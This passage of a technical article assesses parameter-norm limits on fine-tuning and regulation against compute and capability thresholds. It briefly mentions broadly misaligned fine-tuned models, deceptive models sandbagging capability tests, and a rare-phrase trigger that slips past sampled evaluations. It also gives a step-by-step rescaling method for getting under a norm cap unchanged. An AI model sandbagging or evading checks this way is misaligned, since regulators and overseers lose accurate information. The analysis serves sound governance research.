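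A small norm here indicates a solution that training finds easily. In modular addition, that solution is the correct rule when there is enough data and memorisation when there is too little. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it is a model that behaves badly everywhere. The result depends on the data and on what the model has already learned, and the norm does not indicate whether that result is safe.

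A smaller change in the weights can come with a larger change in behaviour. The broad solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions.

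## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights

A fine-tuned model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the original, which avoids many of the problems with comparing norms across unrelated models. A norm budget is therefore more plausible as a limit on how far the weights move than as a limit on how large they are. If a developer has thoroughly tested one model, a rule could let fine-tuned copies skip a full new round of tests as long as their weights stay within a set L2 distance of the tested ones.

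The distance from reference is ‖w − w₀‖, where w₀ is the tested weights and w is the fine-tuned weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the small matrix from earlier, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), to one with rows (3, 0.3) and (4.4, 5). Two entries change, by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5. The rule would have to use the tested model as the reference for every update. If it only limited each update's distance from the previous version, ten updates could move the weights up to ten times as far as the budget allows.

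### Pulling the weights back to where they started

Engineers already use a softer version of this limit. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), which adds the penalty β‖w − w₀‖² to the training loss, where β sets the penalty's strength. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the penalty shrinks the gap between w and w₀ by a fraction 2ηβ at each step. Ordinary weight decay is the same rule with w₀ set to zero.

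The penalty was meant to preserve what an image classifier had learned from its first dataset while it adapted to a second. The 2018 paper found it useful even when training stopped early, and recommended it as the standard baseline. It helps less when the new task is very different. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than plain weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet, which the networks were first trained on. The use closest to a safety measure is in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which applied L2-SP while studying whether reductions in a model's bias survive further fine-tuning.

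A penalty doesn't strictly limit how far the weights move, because a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh it. To enforce a strict limit D, the training program can check the distance from w₀ after each step and, if it exceeds D, shrink w − w₀ to length D.

Scale symmetry is still a problem. In the earlier network a·ReLU(bx), changing a = b = 1 to a = 0.1 and b = 10 moves the weights a distance of about 9 without changing any output. Doubling the output by changing a alone moves them a distance of 1 if a starts at 1, but only 0.001 if a starts at 0.001 and b at 1,000. A developer who chooses how to scale the reference model could therefore make large changes in behaviour while barely moving the weights. A rule could close much of this loophole by requiring the reference model to have balanced weights.

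### From a limit on weights to a limit on outputs

A distance budget would be most valuable if it guaranteed that behaviour stays close too. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than K times that distance. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such K is the spectral norm. A similar argument works for changes to the weights. If fine-tuning adds Δ to a single linear layer W, the output for an input x changes by

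(W + Δ)x − Wx = Δx,

and the length of this change satisfies

‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ‖x‖,

The first step is the definition of the spectral norm ‖Δ‖₂, and the second holds because the Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F is never smaller than the spectral norm. In the example above, ‖Δ‖_F is 0.5 and the input (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the output can move by at most 0.71. It moves by (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The bound holds for every possible input, including untested ones.

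It weakens quickly with depth. Take a ReLU network without biases in which every matrix has spectral norm s and fine-tuning changes each matrix by at most δ, also in spectral norm. Each layer stretches the error it receives by a factor of up to s + δ. It also adds a new error of up to δ times the length of its original input, which can be s^l after l layers. For an input of length 1, these errors add up to at most

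(s + δ)^L − s^L

after L layers. The table gives this bound for δ = 0.01.

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Few inputs, if any, are stretched by the maximum amount in every layer, so for s = 2 the bound gives almost no information about what the network does.

### Transformers trained to have a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the bound small by design. Their bounds limit how much the output changes when the input changes, not when the weights change. The two are closely linked, though, because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to the later layers, which can amplify the difference by up to their own Lipschitz bound.

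Standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues therefore rescaled the attention scores, replaced each residual addition with a weighted average, removed the normalisation steps and capped the weight matrices after every training step. Their transformer, which had about 2 million parameters and was trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though they note the baseline may not have been well tuned.

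The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The cap in the table limits a rescaled version of each matrix's spectral norm.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Cap of 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Cap of 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, a change in the first layer's output would have to be smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴ to guarantee that the final output moves by less than 1. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

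The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the provable bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a guarantee must use the provable bound, because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is too hard in practice.

Even a tight bound would limit only how far the model's scores change. If the first word of a refusal scores 0.2 higher than the first word of a harmful answer, lowering the first score and raising the second by just over 0.1 each reverses their order.

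### The same distance in two directions

The L2 distance treats all directions of change alike. Two changes to an n × n matrix that both have Frobenius norm F therefore count as equally large, even if their effects on the network differ.

The first is rank-one, so it responds to only one input direction. It can be written as F·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. It stretches the input v by a factor of F and sends every input perpendicular to v to zero.

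The second is random noise, which stretches inputs in every direction. The squares of its n stretching factors add up to F², so their root mean square is F/√n. A standard result for large random matrices puts the largest factor at about twice this, or 2F/√n. Dividing F by 2F/√n gives

√n / 2.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, √n is 64, so the rank-one change stretches its best-aligned input about 32 times as much as the noise stretches any input. But on a randomly chosen input of length 1, both changes have the same root-mean-square effect, F/64, so a test on random inputs could easily miss the difference.

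In practice, both weight changes and inputs can line up with particular directions. Newhouse and colleagues note that Adam's updates are often concentrated in a few directions. A LoRA adapter is always concentrated this way because it is built from two small matrices. On the input side, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces tokens with unusually large activations to the input direction that a part of the network stretches most.

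A limit on the spectral norm of each matrix's change would at least distinguish the rank-one change from the noise, but it still wouldn't account for how the effects of changes multiply across layers.

### One weight in Llama-7B

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme known case. Setting one weight of Llama-7B, an open language model, to zero cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. The model could no longer write coherent text. Keeping this "super weight" and zeroing the 7,000 other largest weights instead, some of them larger, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. If those weights were about the same size as the super weight, zeroing them moved the weights √7,000, or about 84, times as far in L2 distance.

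The super weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large activation. This produces a huge activation that the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, while the top prediction without the super weight was "the", at 9%.

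Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions published by Yu and colleagues. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by magnitude alone and found no measurable effect. An inspector therefore can't find the critical weights just by picking the largest ones. Yu and colleagues locate them by running the model and looking for spikes in its activations.

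Subramanian and colleagues also trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B while freezing the rest. Training 4,096 of the largest weights lowered its accuracy on science questions from 61% to 26%, which is close to guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. The choice of weights clearly mattered more than the number, although most of the large weights were probably not super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues list only two for this model.

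### More skill from small changes

Super weights show that a small change can break a model, but improving a model is harder. Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that a small change can make a model more capable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model usually learns to imitate answers from another source.

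Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for over 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two training runs while updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the new models did as well as the originals or slightly better.

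Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, and a typical step in reinforcement learning, about 0.000003, is 26 times smaller. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which such steps can add up. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit precision and found that the models performed identically but the sparsity was gone.

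Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change. For weights near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so the count missed some real changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected for this and still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36–92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6–18.8%). The exact percentages depend on the number format.

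The share of weights that change has only a modest effect on a distance budget. If 14% of the weights move, the L2 distance is about 2.7 times smaller than if all of them moved by the same amount. The small size of the steps does more to limit the distance. If 8,000 steps of 0.000003 behaved like a random walk, they would move a typical weight by about 0.00027. In a model with 7 billion parameters and an RMS weight of 0.02, that is a distance of about 22, or 1.3% of the parameter norm. This is probably an overestimate for reinforcement learning, because that much movement would visibly change most weights even in bfloat16. A budget would have to be tighter than this to stop a model from gaining skill through reinforcement learning, and it would also block much harmless fine-tuning.

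A regulator also cannot monitor only a few known directions for weight changes. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to change weights outside the directions that a weight matrix already stretches most. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that, unlike the changes from supervised fine-tuning, those from reinforcement learning do not share main directions across models.

Small weight changes can also undo safety training, and the broadly misaligned models described earlier usually needed a smaller change than the narrowly misaligned ones.

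### Limiting behaviour instead

Another option is to limit how much the outputs change. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compares networks by the L2 distance between their functions. For networks f and g, this is the square root of the average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over inputs x. Two rescaled copies of the same network are at distance zero, so the measure passes the first test for a proxy.

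In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs from three random starting points. The three sets of weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the functions they computed started at almost the same point and followed a shared path, separating only late in training.

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a limit of this type, a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. Zhu and colleagues write the training goal as maximising the average of

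R(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. Suppose the reference refuses a certain request 99% of the time and the new model refuses it 50% of the time. Treating refusal and compliance as the only two outcomes, the KL divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61.

With β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.16 units of reward, so training can still favour the change if it increases reward by more than that. Some methods, such as DAPO, set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

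A KL penalty does little to restrict the weights. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, 69.8% of parameters stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Changes in a network's outputs have predicted the loss of old skills from fine-tuning better than changes in its weights have. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, in many ways, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in lost accuracy a fitted curve explains.

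| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |

They did not report the plain L2 distance. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot.

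The advantage of KL is less certain in language models, where its R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. These experiments measured lost skills and did not test whether KL can detect a dangerous new skill or a lost safeguard.

### Inputs outside the sample

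Both the function-space distance and the KL penalty are averages over a sample of inputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the new task, not from the old tasks. KL measured this way still predicted forgetting, but other changes may not show up on those prompts.

Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves differently only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. An evaluator who finds no difference in the sample can be 95% confident that the two models differ on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts. For a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 30,000 different responses a day. The calculation also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the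 evaluator, which isn't true of someone looking for the phrase.

A weight distance does not depend on a sample of prompts, because behaviour cannot change on any prompt unless the weights change (if the surrounding software stays the same). But a limit of 22, the estimated distance for 8,000 small training steps, would also permit a rank-one change of size 22 in a single matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, random weights with an RMS of 0.02 would stretch an input by a factor of at most about 2.6. The rank-one change would stretch inputs in one direction by a factor of 22, more than eight times as much.

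## Norm limits compared with the thresholds regulators and laboratories use

No law, company safety framework or detailed policy proposal appears to set a limit on the parameter norm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) rates eleven measures that could help regulators find risky models, from the number of parameters to the number of users, but does not include the norm. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a government register of models that exceed any of several thresholds. These cover training compute, the amount of training data, the number of parameters and certain dangerous capabilities, but not the norm.

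Regulators mostly base their thresholds on training compute, while AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A norm cap would have to improve on these measures or complement them.

### The case for a norm cap

A law requiring extra safety checks for every model with a parameter norm above 3,000 would take little computation to enforce. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and an inspector would only have to read that file once. Two inspectors would get the same answer, apart from rounding. They would not need test questions or information about how the developer trained the model, which would make it easier to check models that appear online with little documentation.

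A norm also has an advantage over a capability test, because a model can't change its norm by deliberately doing badly. Heim and Koessler warn that developers, or deceptive models, could make a model underperform on capability tests in this way, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The law then classes the model as a systemic risk, and its provider has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

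One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so ten thousand of them would take a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁵.

The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Heim and Koessler summarise the rest as the model's types of input and output, its capabilities, its number of registered users and its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users. The parameter norm would not meet the standard in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which states that thresholds under the Act should be "strong predictors"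 of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some duties, such as publishing how a company manages the risks of its models, apply only to "large frontier developers". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these are frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

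The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that New York was still considering a law when California passed its own. New York has since finalised its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute total. They estimate that it usually takes about 1% of the compute used for the main training run, and point out that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to recalculate the total each time. Fine-tuning's share has probably risen since 2024 because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning.

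### What a regulatory proxy needs

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why training compute suits regulators. It tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. (It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.)

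The table rates four measures on the first four criteria. Most of the ratings in the last three rows come from Heim and Koessler, who describe them as a first pass. The ratings for the norm are based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Known before training ends | Outsiders can verify it | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | Low | Only if the developer fixes it | High, given the weights | Low |
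| Parameter count | Low to medium | Yes | High | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Partly | Medium | Low to medium |

A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for each training token. A developer who plans to train 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so a regulator could check the developer's figure against billing records. The main weakness of a compute threshold is that compute predicts capability only roughly.

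Parameter count is easy to check, but changing it doesn't necessarily change how capable the model is. Pruning can lower the count, and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, can raise it.

**Capability evaluations** come closest to measuring what regulators care about. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Pistillo and colleagues add that there is no standard method, and that outside evaluators need much more access than developers have usually granted. Evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model, but a developer planning a training run can't know how the final model will score.

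The parameter norm mostly reflects the parameter count and the training settings, and it carries no information if the developer fixes it in advance. It is also hard to verify for a private model, because an inspector must either get the weights, which developers are especially keen to protect from theft, or trust the developer's own figure. Checking training compute against a cloud company's billing records reveals much less about the model.

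### Hooker's criticism, and the reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

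These comparisons are more direct evidence against a cap on model size than against a cap on compute. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8.8 trillion tokens takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. But Hooker also lists improvements that add little or no training compute, such as giving a model tools, better data or a longer context.

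Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer each question. The model would still be well below both the EU and California thresholds. Counting this extra compute would make a model's legal status depend on how people use it, which is much harder to regulate.

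Hooker also expects developers to exploit loopholes. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could have kept such data just under half of the total so that the general threshold, a thousand times higher, applied instead.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They argue that compute should serve only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select potentially dangerous models.

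The complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk has less force when a compute threshold is used only as a filter, since a harmless model that exceeds it only has to undergo some extra checks. It is a stronger objection when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the filter never selects it. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU can designate individual models, which covers part of the gap, provided that someone notices the model.

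Hooker's own proposal is a threshold that moves each year with the models released, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

A norm cap can't be justified as a crude filter. Even a crude filter has to be more likely to catch the models that matter most than other models, and developers must not be able to avoid it without giving something up.

### A proposal to cap model size

The closest existing proposal to a norm cap is probably a short forum post, *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*. It suggests limiting models to perhaps a couple of hundred billion parameters and building the limit into deep learning software. The post argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a model of limited size could still do almost everything people want, except perhaps scientific research.

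One commenter doubted that returns diminish, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors by a factor of ten. That could save lives in medicine or on the roads, and developers would use this to argue against the cap. Nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become. The commenter thought today's models were unlikely to be within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the best possible efficiency, so a later model under the cap could still be dangerous.

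The software limit would also be easy to get around. Much of the software is open source, and a developer could run a large model a few layers at a time so that the part running never exceeds the limit. The post's author accepted many of these points but still thought a cap would be easier to achieve than solving AI safety. Another commenter preferred limits on the chips.

Developers could also evade a norm cap by running a model in pieces. Because squared norms add, splitting a model into four parts with equal norms gives each part half the norm of the whole. A model with a norm of 5,290 becomes four files with norms of 2,645, all below the cap of 3,000. A law could require developers to count the parts' combined norm, but it would need to define what counts as one model. Hooker raises the same question about compute thresholds, since many products combine several models.

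### Getting the same model under the cap

A developer doesn't need to split the model. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model with a norm of 5,290 is a transformer with query-key normalisation, a normalisation step before every block and a separate output layer. Its gate matrices and output layer account for 28% of the squared norm. The rescalings described earlier can shrink nearly everything else:

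1. Divide the query and key matrices by 16. Query-key normalisation cancels this change.
2. Divide the value matrices, the attention output matrices and the up and down projections by 16. Each block now adds 1/256 as much to the residual stream as before.
3. Divide the token embeddings by 256, so that the whole stream shrinks by the same factor. The normalisation steps restore the original size wherever a block or the output layer reads the stream.
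4. Reduce the small constants inside the normalisation steps to match.

The squared norm starts at about 28 million. About 7.8 million of that (28%) stays the same, and the rest falls from about 20.2 million to less than 0.1 million. The new norm is the square root of the remaining total, about 2,810, so the model meets the norm limit.

Dividing by 16 or 256 normally causes no rounding error, because computers store these numbers in binary and only the exponent changes. The rescaled model therefore gives the same answers as the original. Rescaling takes about as long as copying the file.

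Getting under a compute threshold is much harder than getting under a norm limit. A developer can train for less time or on less data, but with the same methods this generally produces a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. According to research cited by Pistillo and colleagues, this progress in language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months, so regulators have to revisit the threshold. But the progress builds up over years, and a developer can't quickly apply it to a finished model.

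A norm cap could encourage developers to make their models more capable. One honest way to comply is to train with smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay, and Hang and colleagues found that this combination raised benchmark scores.

### Repairing the cap

A regulator could require developers to put the weights into a standard form before measuring the norm. Developers would balance each pair of matrices that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the model's output, fold the gains into the matrices that follow them, and set every scale-invariant matrix to a norm of 1. This would make the four steps above ineffective. It should also place little burden on honest developers, since Kim found that the matrix pairs in eight public models were already close to balanced.

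But setting a matrix's norm to 1 removes that matrix from the measurement. In the example, the cap would then depend mainly on the gate matrices and the output layer. A developer who wanted to pass could try adding a normalisation step after the gate matrices, so that their size no longer mattered either. The regulator would need to keep a list of permitted rescalings for each architecture and update it whenever developers changed their designs.

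The path norm does not require a standard form for ReLU networks, but the existing version does not cover attention. Zhang and Louis found that it varies greatly with the optimiser's settings, so a cap on it would mostly restrict how developers train.

Fixes that close the rescaling loophole would make the norm harder to manipulate, but none would make it track capability. Even the smallest norm that can produce a given function measures how much the function bends rather than how well it performs, so regulators still couldn't use it to identify the models they are looking for.

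### Capability thresholds and risk

AI companies' safety frameworks are usually based on what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that every policy it studied used capability thresholds. Examples include a model's ability to help someone develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself without human help or automate AI research. The companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to securing its weights and adding safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both follow this pattern, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

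A capability threshold specifies the ability that could cause harm, so a company knows what to test for and guard against. If a model comes close to the threshold for cyberattacks, the company can restrict and monitor requests of that kind. The company could not work out which safeguard to add from a norm of 3,100. Capability test results also stay the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that changes the norm but not the model's answers.

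The results of these tests still depend on the set-up. The same weights scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on how they were tested. A company that tests a model with poor tools or too little time to reason may wrongly conclude that the model is safely below a threshold.

Risk also depends on more than capability. Hooker compares two models trained with the same amount of compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one with safety training is much less dangerous. Risk can differ even when the weights are identical. Suppose a company blocks requests for help with cyberattacks in the public version of a model, but not in the version for vetted security researchers. Both versions have the same norm, parameter count and training compute, but someone who steals a researcher's login can get help that the public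 version would block.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticises both compute and capability thresholds because they set duties for developers but hardly address who may use the capabilities. The European Commission lists a model's number of users and its access to tools among the grounds for designating it as a systemic risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and argues that regulation should cover all of a developer's activities. For example, no measurement of the model would reveal the risk created by an employee who sabotages a safety system inside the company. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction because it covers the company as well as the model.

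### Where norms are useful

Norms are most useful to engineers who know how they trained a model and have no reason to make the number look better. Norms can help these engineers find training mistakes. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the equilibrium formula predicts a norm of about 159 for a scale-invariant matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. If an engineer measures about 500 instead, the training program may have used a decay of 0.01, for which the formula predicts 502. This check works only after the norm has had time to settle.

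If one layer's norm drops sharply while its neighbours' norms stay about the same, something may have gone wrong in that layer, as Martin and colleagues suspected in the first GPT model. During training, a sudden jump in a layer's norm is a reason to check the learning rate or the last few batches of data. Engineers can also find the best value of Filatov and colleagues' output norm on a small model, then use it to rule out bad settings for a large one.

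Norms can also catch errors when engineers convert a model from one file format to another. If the new format rounds the weights, the norm of each matrix should barely change, whereas a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents, changes completely. Converting 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 normally changes each weight by at most about 0.4%, so if a matrix's norm differs by 5%, the conversion has probably damaged or mis-scaled the matrix. Matching norms don't prove that the conversion worked, because they would also match if the software had put the right numbers in the wrong places. To check for this, the engineer can run both copies on a few prompts and compare their answers.
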